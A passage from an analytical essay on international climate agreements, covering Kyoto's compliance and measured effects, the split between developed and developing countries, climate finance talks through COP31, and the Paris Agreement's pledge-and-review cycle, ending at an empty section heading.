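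The official accounts took longer. Parties had 100 days, until 18 November 2015, to acquire any units they still needed. In August 2016 the convention's secretariat released final accounts for 36 parties (35 countries and the European Union), but IISD (2016), a policy institute that follows environmental negotiations, noted that the secretariat could not complete Ukraine's because the accounting data were missing. The UNFCCC's *Final Compilation and Accounting Report for the first commitment period* (2016) dates Ukraine's report to the end of August 2017. Ukraine had an enormous surplus, so there was never any doubt that it had met its emissions target, but the protocol also required it to report its data.

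Perfect compliance is less impressive given how lenient the rules were. Shishlov and colleagues calculated that participants beat their joint target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Surplus allowances from the former communist economies explain 2.2 billion of this, and the land-use rules contributed 0.4 billion. If the United States and Canada had taken part with their actual emissions, the margin would have been another billion smaller. Adjusting for any one of these would still leave the group within its target, but adjusting for all three, by simple addition, would put it 1.2 billion tonnes a year over.

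### Did the protocol reduce emissions?

The accounts cannot show what countries would have emitted without Kyoto. Grubb, a professor of climate policy at University College London, makes the strongest case that the protocol changed behaviour. Emissions in the European Union and Japan during 2008–2012 were at least 20 per cent below the central projections made after 1997. Compliance cost the European Union less than 0.1 per cent of its national income, and Japan even less. These costs were a quarter to a tenth of what many experts had predicted.

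Projections from the late 1990s are a poor baseline because they did not include the financial crisis. Morel and Shishlov report that developed countries' annual emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009. Low costs could also equally mean that cutting emissions was cheaper than experts feared or that countries needed to cut very little.

The main policy that Kyoto might have caused is the European Union's emissions trading system, which limits emissions from power stations and large factories. The Kyoto commitment encouraged governments to create it. But the Union approved the system in 2003, before Russia had ratified the protocol and when nobody knew whether it would take effect. Morel and Shishlov therefore regard the causal link as unclear. If Kyoto did lead to the system, it influenced policy before it was legally binding, much as the first sulphur protocol may have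 done.

Statistical studies estimate the protocol's effect by comparing countries rather than relying on projections. In *Did the Kyoto Protocol Fail?*, Grunewald and Martínez-Zarzoso (2016) used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. They matched countries with Kyoto obligations to similar countries without them and compared changes in the two groups' emissions. They found that the obligations reduced carbon dioxide emissions by about 7 per cent on average.

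Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, also examined where the emissions went. They studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 and compared the carbon each country emitted at home with its footprint, which counts the carbon released in making everything it consumes, including imports. Countries that ratify climate treaties may be greener to begin with, so Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which would ratify Kyoto. Joining the court reflects a willingness to join international agreements but should not itself affect emissions. Kyoto commitments cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce footprints, because the carbon in imports made up the difference.

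*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, a 2015 study of trade between pairs of countries, found that countries with Kyoto targets imported about 8 per cent more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without them. Economists call it leakage when a limit on emissions in one place moves them to another. The Montreal Protocol had restricted trade with non-parties partly to prevent this, but Kyoto had no equivalent restriction.

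Two later studies used synthetic controls, the method Isaksen applied to the air pollution protocols, with conflicting results on whether Kyoto reduced emissions. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, constructed a comparison for each of several major emitters with binding targets and found very little evidence of any reduction. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, used a version of the method that estimates an average effect across many countries, and estimated that Kyoto had lowered their emissions by about 7 per cent.

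Some of this disagreement arises because some methods can detect smaller effects than others. A country's emissions can easily change by several per cent with its weather, industry and fuel prices, so an effect of 7 per cent may be undetectable in one country but clear in an average over thirty countries. However, an average can also reflect other things the ratifying countries shared. Most were European, and Europe was moving from coal and oil to gas and from industry to services during the same years.

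Finding good comparisons is also hard. Almost every rich country had a target, so researchers must compare Germany or Japan largely with developing economies that were growing much faster. As with the sulphur protocol, the result may depend on the starting year they choose. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, many ratified it around 2002, it entered into force in 2005, and its limits applied from 2008 to 2012. Some of the data stop before the end of that period.

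Leakage can also distort the comparison group. Suppose two identical countries each emit 100 units, and only one has a target. If a factory emitting 3 units moves from the country with the target to the one without, their emissions become 97 and 103. Comparing the two would suggest that the target cut emissions by 6 units, although the world total is still 200. The recurring figure of 7 per cent is therefore a fairly consistent estimate of the gap between countries with targets and those without, not three independent confirmations that Kyoto reduced global emissions.

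Between 1990 and 2010 industrial output in the participating countries outside the former communist bloc rose by 2.9 per cent, while direct industrial emissions fell by 20.6 per cent, so the movement of Western industry abroad does not fully explain the fall. Industry in these countries emitted less per unit of output, although Morel and Shishlov could not determine how much of this came from greater efficiency and how much from a shift towards products that need less energy. The same countries' consumption-based carbon dioxide emissions nevertheless rose by 5.9 per cent between 1990 and 2011.

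Kyoto probably lowered emissions inside the countries with targets by a modest amount. Nobody has shown convincingly that it lowered the world's.

### Copenhagen and the second round

Kyoto's targets covered only 2008–2012, so governments had to negotiate new ones, and they did so on two tracks. Talks on a second Kyoto period began in Montreal in 2005 and concerned only developed countries that had joined the protocol. In 2007, at Bali, governments opened parallel talks under the convention that included the United States and considered action by developing countries. Developing countries wanted to keep the Kyoto track because the protocol set binding targets only for developed ones. Japan and Russia saw little reason to accept new limits under Kyoto unless the United States and China accepted comparable duties.

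Both tracks were meant to finish at the Copenhagen COP in December 2009. Delegates arrived without an agreed text, and in the last hours leaders of countries including the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated a short accord. It contained the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, a promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and an invitation to states to submit their own targets. In the closing session, several governments, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, objected to the text or to how the leaders had produced it. The COP could not adopt the accord by consensus, so it only "took note" of it.

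The Copenhagen Accord was influential even though the COP had only taken note of it, which gave it hardly any formal standing. The next year, the COP at Cancún put the Accord's main elements into formal decisions. More than 90 countries made quantified pledges, including every major economy, which Kyoto had never achieved. None of the pledges was legally binding, and they were hard to compare because states picked their own base years and accounting rules. Bodansky and Diringer judged that together the pledges fell well short of what the 2°C goal required.

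Canada announced in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, shortly before the first five-year period ended. Its emissions over that period exceeded its allowance by 728 million tonnes. Under the penalty rule it would have owed about 946 million tonnes in the next period, but withdrawing freed it from that obligation. The government said that staying in would have meant sending $14 billion abroad, which implies a price of roughly $20 a tonne. Morel and Shishlov calculated that credits to cover the whole shortfall would have cost only $70–80 million at the prices of early 2014. Canadian demand would have pushed those prices up, and ministers in 2011 could not have known how far they would fall. Even so, the gap between the two estimates suggests that expense was not the only reason for leaving.

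At Doha in December 2012 the parties amended the protocol to add a second period, from 2013 to 2020. Thirty-seven countries, with less than 15 per cent of world emissions, committed to cutting their emissions by 18 per cent from the base year. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no new targets. To deal with the surplus allowances, the amendment also capped each country's new allocation at its average emissions in 2008–2010. The cap turned Ukraine's offer of a 24 per cent cut into an effective cut of 58 per cent. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine complained that the meeting had ignored their objections to the amendment and threatened not to take part.

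The Doha Amendment needed ratification by three-fourths of the protocol's parties, or 144 states. Most parties had no targets and little reason to hurry. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed. The countries with targets had been applying them anyway, and the UNFCCC's *Final Compilation and Accounting Report for the second commitment period* contains their closing accounts. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, usually take effect within months.

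### What sank the Kyoto model

Victor partly blames the protocol's binding form. Research on European air and sea pollution had suggested that governments accept less ambitious goals when the goals are binding, because they are unsure they can meet them. Morel and Shishlov agree that the binding form may have discouraged participation, and add that it brought little benefit, since the only real sanction was embarrassment.

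The pledges after Copenhagen offer some support for this view, but they are weak evidence about binding law in particular. Japan, Russia and Canada refused binding targets for Kyoto's second period but offered voluntary ones. Under the new system, however, states also set their own targets, and the United States and China were making pledges too. Any of these changes could have brought the three governments back in.

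American politics seriously damaged the protocol, which lost its largest member and, with it, most of the expected demand for allowances. But American participation would not have made the first round demanding. Morel and Shishlov found that developed countries would still have met their joint target with the United States and Canada included, because of the Eastern surplus and the financial crisis. American opposition was partly a response to Kyoto's narrow coverage. In the Byrd–Hagel resolution, months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had unanimously opposed any treaty that set limits for developed countries and none for developing ones.

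Narrow coverage is therefore the best single explanation. The countries that accepted first-round targets produced only about a quarter of world emissions, and China and India, where emissions were growing fastest, had no limits. Every government with a target could see that its efforts affected a shrinking share of world emissions while its competitors were free to expand. *From Rio to Paris*, a chapter published by E-International Relations, describes Kyoto as a treaty that put efficacy ahead of consensus. That is true only of its legal form, because negotiators had secured much of the participation by granting surplus allowances, forest credits and special exemptions, which left the treaty with very little efficacy.

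The framework convention performed better than its protocol. It brought governments from a voluntary aim to binding targets in less than four years, and its forum survived the failure at Copenhagen. Its reporting system, which Kyoto's rules made much stricter, let governments compare one another's emissions every year. Morel and Shishlov counted these reporting procedures among Kyoto's main successes and thought the next agreement should prioritize them over binding targets.

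Kyoto also made doing nothing the easiest way for a government to escape its limits. Under the Montreal Protocol, a limit stays in force until the parties change it, so a government that wants weaker rules has to persuade the others. Kyoto's limits expired at the end of 2012. Governments that wanted to keep them had to negotiate a new set and then wait for 144 ratifications, and any government could avoid the new limits by declining them.

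## Different duties for developed and developing countries

Kyoto's narrow coverage goes back to a principle in the 1992 climate convention (UNFCCC). Under Article 3, parties should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All states share a duty to act, but developed states must do more and act first. The negotiators listed the developed states by name, and those lists have shaped most later disputes over who must cut emissions and who must pay.

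### Two reasons for unequal duties

One justification for these different duties is past emissions. Carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries, so today's warming comes partly from fuel that people burned long ago, mostly in developed countries. The convention's preamble notes that these countries produced the largest share of historical emissions. On this view, they should do the most to fix the problem because they caused most of it, regardless of what they can now afford.

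The other justification is that rich countries have more capacity to act now. They can replace their power stations without giving up hospitals or rural electricity, which poor countries often can't do. The preamble adds that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and that their share of global emissions would grow as they met their needs.

The two reasons, past emissions and capacity, mostly apply to the same countries, so it was easy to put both in one sentence. But in 1992 Russia and Ukraine had large past emissions and collapsing economies, while Singapore and the Gulf oil states had high incomes and a short history of emitting. A country's capacity can also change within a generation, whereas its past emissions remain.

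### From a principle to fixed lists

Annex I of the convention lists 35 states and the European Community. The states are those that belonged to the OECD at the time, plus eleven formerly communist countries that were moving to a market economy. These parties accepted the voluntary aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The parties also listed in Annex II must provide money as well. Annex II omits only the eleven formerly communist countries, so they had to lead on emissions because of their past emissions but did not have to pay.

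The convention sets no criteria, such as wealth or emissions, for which countries belong in either annex. Article 4.2 required the COP to review the lists by the end of 1998, but any change needed the approval of the country concerned. A country that had grown rich could therefore stay off both lists for as long as it liked. It could also volunteer for the commitments of Annex I countries, though few governments had reason to.

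Turkey was on both lists because it was an OECD member, although it was much poorer than most of the other countries on them. It refused to join the convention on those terms. The parties agreed in 2001 to take it off Annex II, and it joined in 2004.

The climate convention has always distinguished between countries in other ways besides the lists in its annexes. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) notes that many duties apply only "as appropriate" or "if feasible", and that the convention recognises the special needs of nine groups of developing countries, from small islands to fossil fuel exporters. The convention does not define these groups, so countries decide for themselves whether they belong. Formally, the groups matter only for assistance, while the annexes determined which countries had to limit emissions.

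### The Berlin Mandate and the Senate's reply

At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, developing countries refused binding limits. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* records their arguments that developed countries bore the historical responsibility, and that developing countries had less money and had to put development and poverty reduction first. The resulting Berlin Mandate called for stronger commitments from Annex I countries. It also ruled out new commitments for all other countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows the talks.

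This went further than the convention, under which every party has some duties and developed countries have additional ones and should "take the lead". At least for the next round, developed countries were now to act alone.

The Clinton administration accepted the mandate against the advice of several members of Congress. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, describe the anger this caused in the Senate, where members felt that nobody had listened to them. In July 1997 the Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to none. The text, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), set two conditions for signing a climate agreement:

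- It must not commit Annex I countries to limit emissions unless it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period.
- It must not seriously harm the American economy.

The first condition was less strict than is often assumed. Senators asked for commitments "to limit or reduce" emissions, not for equal cuts, so a developing country could have met it by promising slower growth in its emissions. The second condition was so vague that senators could have used it to reject almost any treaty.

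The resolution had no legal force, but it had passed 95–0, and a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) recounts that developing countries did not change their position at Kyoto despite Vice President Al Gore's efforts, and that the White House never sent the protocol to the Senate. In 2001 President Bush cited the Senate vote and the exemption of China and India when he rejected the protocol.

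Hovi and his colleagues asked 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about three explanations for why negotiators agreed on a treaty that the United States was so unlikely to ratify. Other delegations may have thought the Senate was bluffing. Europeans may have preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a modest one with it. Or the Clinton administration may have already given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that made it look climate-friendly. The last explanation got the most support, but also some harsh criticism. If it is right, the developing-country exemption was only part of the obstacle to ratification, because senators from coal, oil and manufacturing states would have resisted a price on carbon anyway.

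### How the lists aged

When governments drafted the convention, industrialised countries produced two-thirds of annual greenhouse gas emissions, excluding deforestation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). By 2023 the Annex I countries' share was roughly 30 per cent, so even eliminating all their emissions would have left more than two-thirds of the world total. China alone emitted about as much that year as all of them combined.

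Some of the classifications were out of date even before Kyoto. The Senate's resolution named Mexico and South Korea among the developing countries, although both had joined the OECD by then. Neither moved to Annex I. The resolution also warned that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of the OECD as early as 2015, and if anything this happened sooner.

Other measures favour the developing countries. The United States has produced about a quarter of the carbon dioxide released from fossil fuels since the industrial revolution, compared with roughly 15 per cent for China and under 5 per cent for India. In 2023, emissions per person were about 14 tonnes in the United States, 8 in China and 2 in India. India's case for lighter duties is still strong on every measure except its national total. China's case is much weaker than in 1992, because its emissions per person now exceed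 those of several European countries.

### The ozone alternative

The Montreal Protocol also treats developing countries differently, but it gives them binding limits. Under Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year could delay compliance by ten years. Developing countries therefore had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and that deadline did not change when developed countries made their own deadline earlier.

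In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, which developed countries pay into. It covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of the cleaner option. If a refrigerator factory can replace worn-out equipment for $2 million, and equipment that avoids CFCs costs $2.6 million, the incremental cost is $0.6 million. A committee with equal numbers from developed and developing countries approves the spending. A developing country that cannot comply because the money has not arrived may notify the other parties, who then decide what to do. In the meantime, they cannot use the non-compliance procedure against it.

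On paper, the climate convention contains much the same bargain. Annex II countries must meet the "agreed full incremental costs" of developing countries' measures, and under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on that support. But those commitments included no emission limits, so there was no definite task whose cost could be calculated. *The institutionalization of a cleavage* (Castro and Kammerer, 2021) reports wide agreement among scholars that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it gave developing countries more time and technical help without exempting them.

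That probably gives the design too much credit. Replacing a few families of chemicals has cost the fund a few billion dollars over three decades, far less than replacing the world's energy supply would. Developing countries that stayed out also faced trade restrictions. The grace period is the more transferable feature. It ended on a fixed date unless the parties agreed otherwise, whereas a country stays outside Annex I until it agrees to change that.

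### Self-chosen targets and a duty to pay

The division between Annex I and other countries had begun to weaken before the 2015 Paris Agreement. The 2007 Bali plan, as Bodansky and Diringer point out, referred to "developed" and "developing" countries instead of the annexes, and it asked for action from both. China and India made voluntary pledges at Copenhagen. In 2011, at Durban, governments decided that the next agreement would be "applicable to all".

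American politics pushed in the same direction. *Paris agreement on climate change*, a study of the United States' part in the talks, says President Obama sought an agreement that would not need Senate ratification. Such an agreement could not contain new legal obligations for the United States, so his negotiators turned to a pledge-and-review system. Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, notes that the Senate's Byrd-Hagel resolution covered later agreements as well as Kyoto and influenced three administrations. She finds it odd that the resolution played no apparent role in the later American debate over staying in the Paris Agreement.

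Under the Paris Agreement, every party must prepare its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The pledge is meant to reflect the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities "in the light of different national circumstances", a phrase that lets each government decide what its circumstances justify. The agreement says developed countries "should" continue to take the lead with absolute, economy-wide emission targets. The final draft used "shall", which would have created a legal duty, but the American delegation had the word changed on the last day.

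The Paris Agreement lets each state decide how much to cut its emissions, but it keeps the convention's division between developed and developing countries on finance. Article 9.1 says developed countries "shall" provide financial resources to developing ones, continuing their obligations under the convention. Article 9.2 only encourages other countries to contribute. The agreement does not list or define developed countries, and Article 9.1 does not specify an amount, so governments still disagree about who must pay and how much.

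### From $100 billion to $300 billion

Business Standard's *COP31 opens with climate finance clash as rich, developing nations spar* reports that developed countries first met their Copenhagen promise of $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late, and that the OECD's total for 2024 was $136.7 billion. That total combines money that governments "provided" with private investment that they "mobilised". If a government lends $20 million to a solar project and this attracts $30 million from a private investor, up to $50 million may count. Developing countries want the talks to focus on the public money, and on grants and cheap loans that add little to their debts.

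At COP29 in Baku in 2024, governments set a new climate finance goal. Down To Earth's *COP31 adopts climate finance work programme* reports that developed countries are to "take the lead" in mobilising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, and that all public and private sources together should reach $1.3 trillion. The $300 billion is three times the Copenhagen promise, and reaching it from the 2024 total requires growth of a little over 7 per cent a year, before inflation. Governments did not set either figure by adding up the cost of particular measures, as the Multilateral Fund's budgets do, so they have no agreed way to tell whether $300 billion is enough.

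Developing countries responded by returning to the legal duty in Article 9.1. In 2025 Bolivia, on behalf of a group that includes India, proposed a work programme on it. At COP30 in Belém that year, governments agreed to two years of talks on finance, "including" Article 9.1, within Article 9 "as a whole". *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* (Palmuu, 2026) calls this a watered-down compromise. Its publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries' interests, but the wording of the decision supports that description, because each side could read it as a mandate for the discussion it wanted.

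Developed and developing countries disagreed over the climate finance work programme at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, which ended without an overall text. The European Union opposed giving the programme its own agenda item, but lost. The Group of 77 and China, which negotiates for 134 developing countries, argued that Article 9.1 continues the duty to pay under the convention. According to Raman's *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1* (2026), the group also wanted to discuss how Annex II countries should divide the bill among themselves. Developed countries preferred to discuss new contributors, which Exame's *COP31* (2026) identifies as China and the Gulf states. By the second week, the draft still had 74 passages in brackets, which mark text that negotiators disagree on.

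Governments eventually extended the programme through 2027 and 2028, with two chairs and an annual report, but did not settle its scope. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank quoted by Down To Earth (2026), called the outcome largely procedural.

At COP30, governments agreed to triple finance for adaptation, which helps countries cope with the effects of warming, by 2035, but they did not set a baseline. International public finance for adaptation was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, so tripling it would give $85–95 billion. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports a proposed target of $120 billion, which implies a baseline of $40 billion, but COP31 adopted neither. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* reports that a Ghanaian minister, speaking for the African negotiators, told the conference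 that "a commitment without a baseline cannot be called finance". Even $120 billion would cover well under half of the $305 billion a year that developing countries are expected to need by 2035.

### Was the division worth it?

The case against the annexes is that they gave more than a hundred governments a reason to resist change. Castro and Kammerer tested this using a record of which countries agreed and disagreed in the talks between 1995 and 2013. Countries were more likely to cooperate with members of their own group, even after accounting for wealth, ties between countries and other characteristics. Non-Annex I countries, which range from Bangladesh to Saudi Arabia, cooperated with each other more than Annex I countries did, even though Annex I countries are more alike. Castro and Kammerer attribute this mainly to non-Annex I countries' shared exemption from emission limits, and found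 little sign of a group identity that grew over time.

Argentina's experience fits that explanation. In 1998 it announced that it would accept a voluntary target, then drew up one that linked emissions to economic output. Neither the convention nor the protocol provided for such a target. Argentina could have joined Annex I, but it might have lost aid, and joining would have put pressure on other developing countries to follow.

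The statistical evidence doesn't establish that the annexes caused all of the unity among developing countries, which had negotiated as a bloc since the 1960s and would probably have shown some unity anyway. But the exemption gave the treaty's American opponents their best argument, and later helped turn Japan, Russia and Canada against new Kyoto targets.

Defenders of the division can reply that without it there would have been no global treaty to tighten. In 1992 developing countries had contributed little to the problem and urgently needed cheap energy. Limiting their emissions would have made them pay for damage that richer countries had done, and many would surely have stayed out, as Turkey did over its own listing. With the division in place, nearly every state joined, so China and India were already members and preparing national reports when they made their first pledges. In January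 2026 the United States, which had always had a say in the convention's terms, announced that it would leave.

This is a good argument for unequal duties but a weaker one for permanent lists. In 1992, negotiators could have exempted developing countries and also agreed on an income or emissions level at which the exemption would end, much as the ozone treaty did with its threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person. Developing countries might have rejected that too, since energy matters far more to growth than CFCs do. But a threshold would have been easier to agree on before anyone knew which countries would exceed it. By the time South Korea and China had become large emitters, it would have meant new duties for them in particular, and the convention let each of them block any change to its own place on the lists.

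## The Paris Agreement and its five-year pledges

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and it entered into force less than eleven months later. After Kyoto's troubles, most negotiators believed they could not impose emission limits on one another, so they built the new treaty on pledge and review, with each state making a new pledge every five years. Only parties to the 1992 climate convention (UNFCCC) can join the agreement, so it is effectively a protocol, though it is not called one. Its goal is to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels while trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

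The first pledges fell far short of the agreement's temperature goal. Young noted in 2016 that, even by optimistic assessments, warming would reach about 3.5°C if every state fully kept its pledge. The agreement could therefore succeed only if later pledges were much stronger.

### From one pledge to the next

| Step | What happens | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Each state files a nationally determined contribution (NDC) | Filing is binding; meeting the target is not |
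| Domestic measures | The state adopts policies aimed at its target | It must pursue them, but they need not succeed |
| Transparency report | The state reports its emissions and progress every two years, and experts review the report | Binding, with some leeway for developing countries |
| Global stocktake | The parties assess their collective progress every five years | The parties must hold it, but it sets no national targets |
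| Next pledge | The state files a new NDC that "will" go beyond the last one | Filing is binding; the force of "will" is disputed |
| Compliance committee | Twelve experts look into missing pledges and reports | No penalties |

Governments completed the first stocktake in Dubai in December 2023. The first transparency reports were due at the end of 2024, and the pledges for 2035, which were meant to take account of the stocktake, were due in February 2025. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* dates the next stocktake to 2028 and warns that uncertainty over the timing of the IPCC's next scientific report could complicate it. States then file another round of pledges in 2030.

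The rule that each pledge should go beyond the last is called progression. It is hard to check because states choose their own base years and types of target. A state can also satisfy it without doing more than it already would have. Suppose a country emits 100 units and existing policies will bring that down to 80 by 2030 and 70 by 2035. It could pledge 90 for 2030 and 78 for 2035. The second pledge is stronger than the first, but neither has any depth, because existing policies are already enough to meet both easily.

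The compliance committee can do little about weak pledges. It can open a case on its own initiative when a state fails to file a pledge or a required report, but it may not judge whether a target is ambitious enough. The agreement requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so its main tools are advice and a public finding that a pledge or report is missing. The stocktake assesses the parties only as a group, so outside analysts, campaigners and other governments have to identify which pledges are weak.

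### Has projected warming fallen?

Each year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an *Emissions Gap Report*, which estimates warming this century under existing policies and under the pledges. The table gives its main estimates in degrees Celsius. Warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below each figure. Where there are two figures for pledges, the higher one leaves out promises that depend on foreign aid or other conditions.

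| Edition | Current policies | Pledges met in full | Pledges and net-zero targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | just below 4 | 3–3.5 | – |
| 2019 | 3.5 | 3.0–3.2 | – |
| 2021 | 2.8 | 2.6–2.7 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 2.8 | 2.4–2.6 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 3.0 | 2.5–2.9 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.1 | 2.6–2.8 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 2.8 | 2.3–2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The editions missing from the table put warming under the pledges at around 3°C or slightly more. The 2015 figure for current policies is UNEP's estimate, published ten years later, for the policies in place when governments adopted the agreement.

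Some of the movement in the table comes from changes in method. The 2023 estimates rose partly because UNEP used a larger set of models. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) then lowered its projections by about 0.3°C. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, attribute 0.2°C of that drop to new policies and pledges and 0.1°C to revised methods. The coming American withdrawal was expected to cancel another 0.1°C, leaving about 0.1°C of lasting progress from this round of pledges.

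A year later, the warming estimate if countries fully met their pledges was back up to 2.6°C. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) quotes UNEP as attributing the increase to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the estimated gap between policies and pledges shrank largely because UNEP had replaced the American pledge with a projection of current American policy. Other governments had made little overall progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

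UNEP also changed the standard it measures the pledges against. Earlier editions used a path that kept warming to 1.5°C or exceeded it by less than 0.1°C. In 2026 UNEP concluded that this was no longer possible and switched to a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) puts the 2035 gap between the pledges and the new path at 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the old path, so the change of standard alone reduced it by more than a third.

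Even the easier path requires emissions to fall by an average of 5.7 per cent a year between 2025 and 2035. The pledges would cut them by 11–15 per cent over the decade, or 1.2–1.6 per cent a year.

Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, has found much the same trend as UNEP, although its figures are central estimates and so not directly comparable with UNEP's. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, slightly more than a year earlier and the same as in 2021–2024. It attributes the rise mostly to updated data and concludes that global climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years".

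UNEP's estimates of future warming can evidently move by 0.2 or 0.3°C with little change in what governments are doing. Its estimate under current policies has fallen by roughly 1°C since 2015, which is too much to explain in this way, although revised methods may account for part of it. Most of the fall had occurred by 2021, before the current round of pledges began.

### Late pledges and small cuts

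About 95 per cent of states missed the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 pledges. By that September, 64 parties had filed or announced one. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports that the convention's secretariat had received 127 new pledges, covering 154 parties, by the end of August 2026. The European Union and its 27 members file a single pledge but count as 28 parties. About 40 parties still had no new pledge.

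If states carry out these pledges, the secretariat expects global emissions in 2035 to be 6 per cent below their 2019 level, or 9 per cent if the conditional parts are included. According to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), the IPCC's pathways require cuts of about 60 per cent for 1.5°C and 37 per cent for 2°C. In 2025 the secretariat had estimated a 10 per cent cut, but that estimate included the United States and relied on modelling for many missing pledges, so the drop to 6 per cent is not evidence that the remaining parties weakened their promises.

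UNEP's 2025 report found that the new pledges and updated estimates had narrowed the expected gap in 2035 by 4–6 billion tonnes; annual emissions in 2024 were 57.7 billion tonnes. The new pledges did not narrow the gap in 2030. The agreement allows a state to strengthen its pledge at any time, but by September 2025 only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1 per cent of world emissions, had updated their 2030 targets. No member of the G20, the group of large economies that produces more than three-quarters of emissions, had strengthened its 2030 target.

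Compliance is also a poor measure of how ambitious these pledges are. UNEP expected Russia and Turkey to cut emissions faster than they had promised, and expected the United Kingdom and Canada to fall short. Ranking states by whether they are on course to meet their pledges would therefore put Russia above the United Kingdom, although the British target is probably much more demanding.

### Would each round be easier than the last?

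Supporters of the agreement have an economic reason to expect stronger pledges. A pledge leads to policies that create demand for solar panels, batteries and heat pumps. Manufacturers expand and learn to make them more cheaply. The next cut in emissions then costs less, and the country has more firms and workers who profit from such cuts and will lobby for more. Sachs calls the result an "upward spiral", in which governments commit to deeper cuts and achieve them.

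When governments signed the whaling convention in 1946, most members had influential whaling industries. Young recounts that by 1982 substitutes had replaced most whale products and several important members had stopped whaling, which made the moratorium much easier to adopt. Whale-watching companies later gained an interest in keeping whales alive. Young saw the coal industry as a possible obstacle to a similar change in climate policy. In 2016 there was some reason to think it was losing influence in China, but hardly any sign of this in the United States.

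The other source of hope is pressure between governments. A state that files a weak pledge, or fails to meet a strong one, might worry about its reputation and do better next time. Sachs calls this the "peer pressure proposition" and raises three objections to it.

He first argues that domestic interests will probably outweigh concern about a country's reputation abroad, because voters and industries can remove a government, while foreign diplomats can only criticize it. France had presided over the Paris conference, yet in 2018 its government suspended a fuel tax increase that had set off the "yellow vest" riots. The following year, Australian voters re-elected a coalition that supported coal.

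Sachs also argues that "naming and shaming" has a weak record with climate laggards. A later example is the United States, which UNEP identified in 2026 as the only major economy where emissions had increased dramatically the year before. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that the American government responded with a statement, printed in UNEP's report, that it did not endorse or agree with the analysis. Shame is more likely to work on governments that already want to be seen as climate leaders, and they seldom have the weakest pledges.

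The third objection is that emission cuts won't necessarily become easier. This has held up less well for electricity. Since 2015, renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast. But countries tend to make their cheapest cuts first, and replacing a coal plant with solar panels is easier than making steel or flying aircraft without fossil fuels. Avoiding a tonne of emissions may cost less than it did in 2015, but because of delay, governments now have to cut more each year. UNEP's earlier 1.5°C path required cuts of 5.0 per cent a year, while a path with more warming now requires 5.7 per cent.

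Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested peer pressure in the laboratory in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Volunteers played for money in groups that faced a shared loss unless their members contributed enough to prevent it. Each group chose a collective target, and its members announced individual pledges before deciding how much to contribute. In some groups, members could also review one another's choices by expressing approval or disapproval. The prospect of review raised the targets and pledges but had little effect on the amounts people contributed.

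The experiment tests peer pressure fairly directly because it left out nearly everything else. Players could not invent a cheaper way to contribute, and they did not answer to voters or industries. It therefore supports Sachs's doubts about reputation but has no bearing on the economic argument. Governments also deal with one another for decades over trade and security as well as climate, so a bad reputation could harm them more than it harmed a volunteer in a laboratory. Even so, a process that raises promises more than contributions is a poor basis for a ratchet.

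### Paris or cheaper solar panels?

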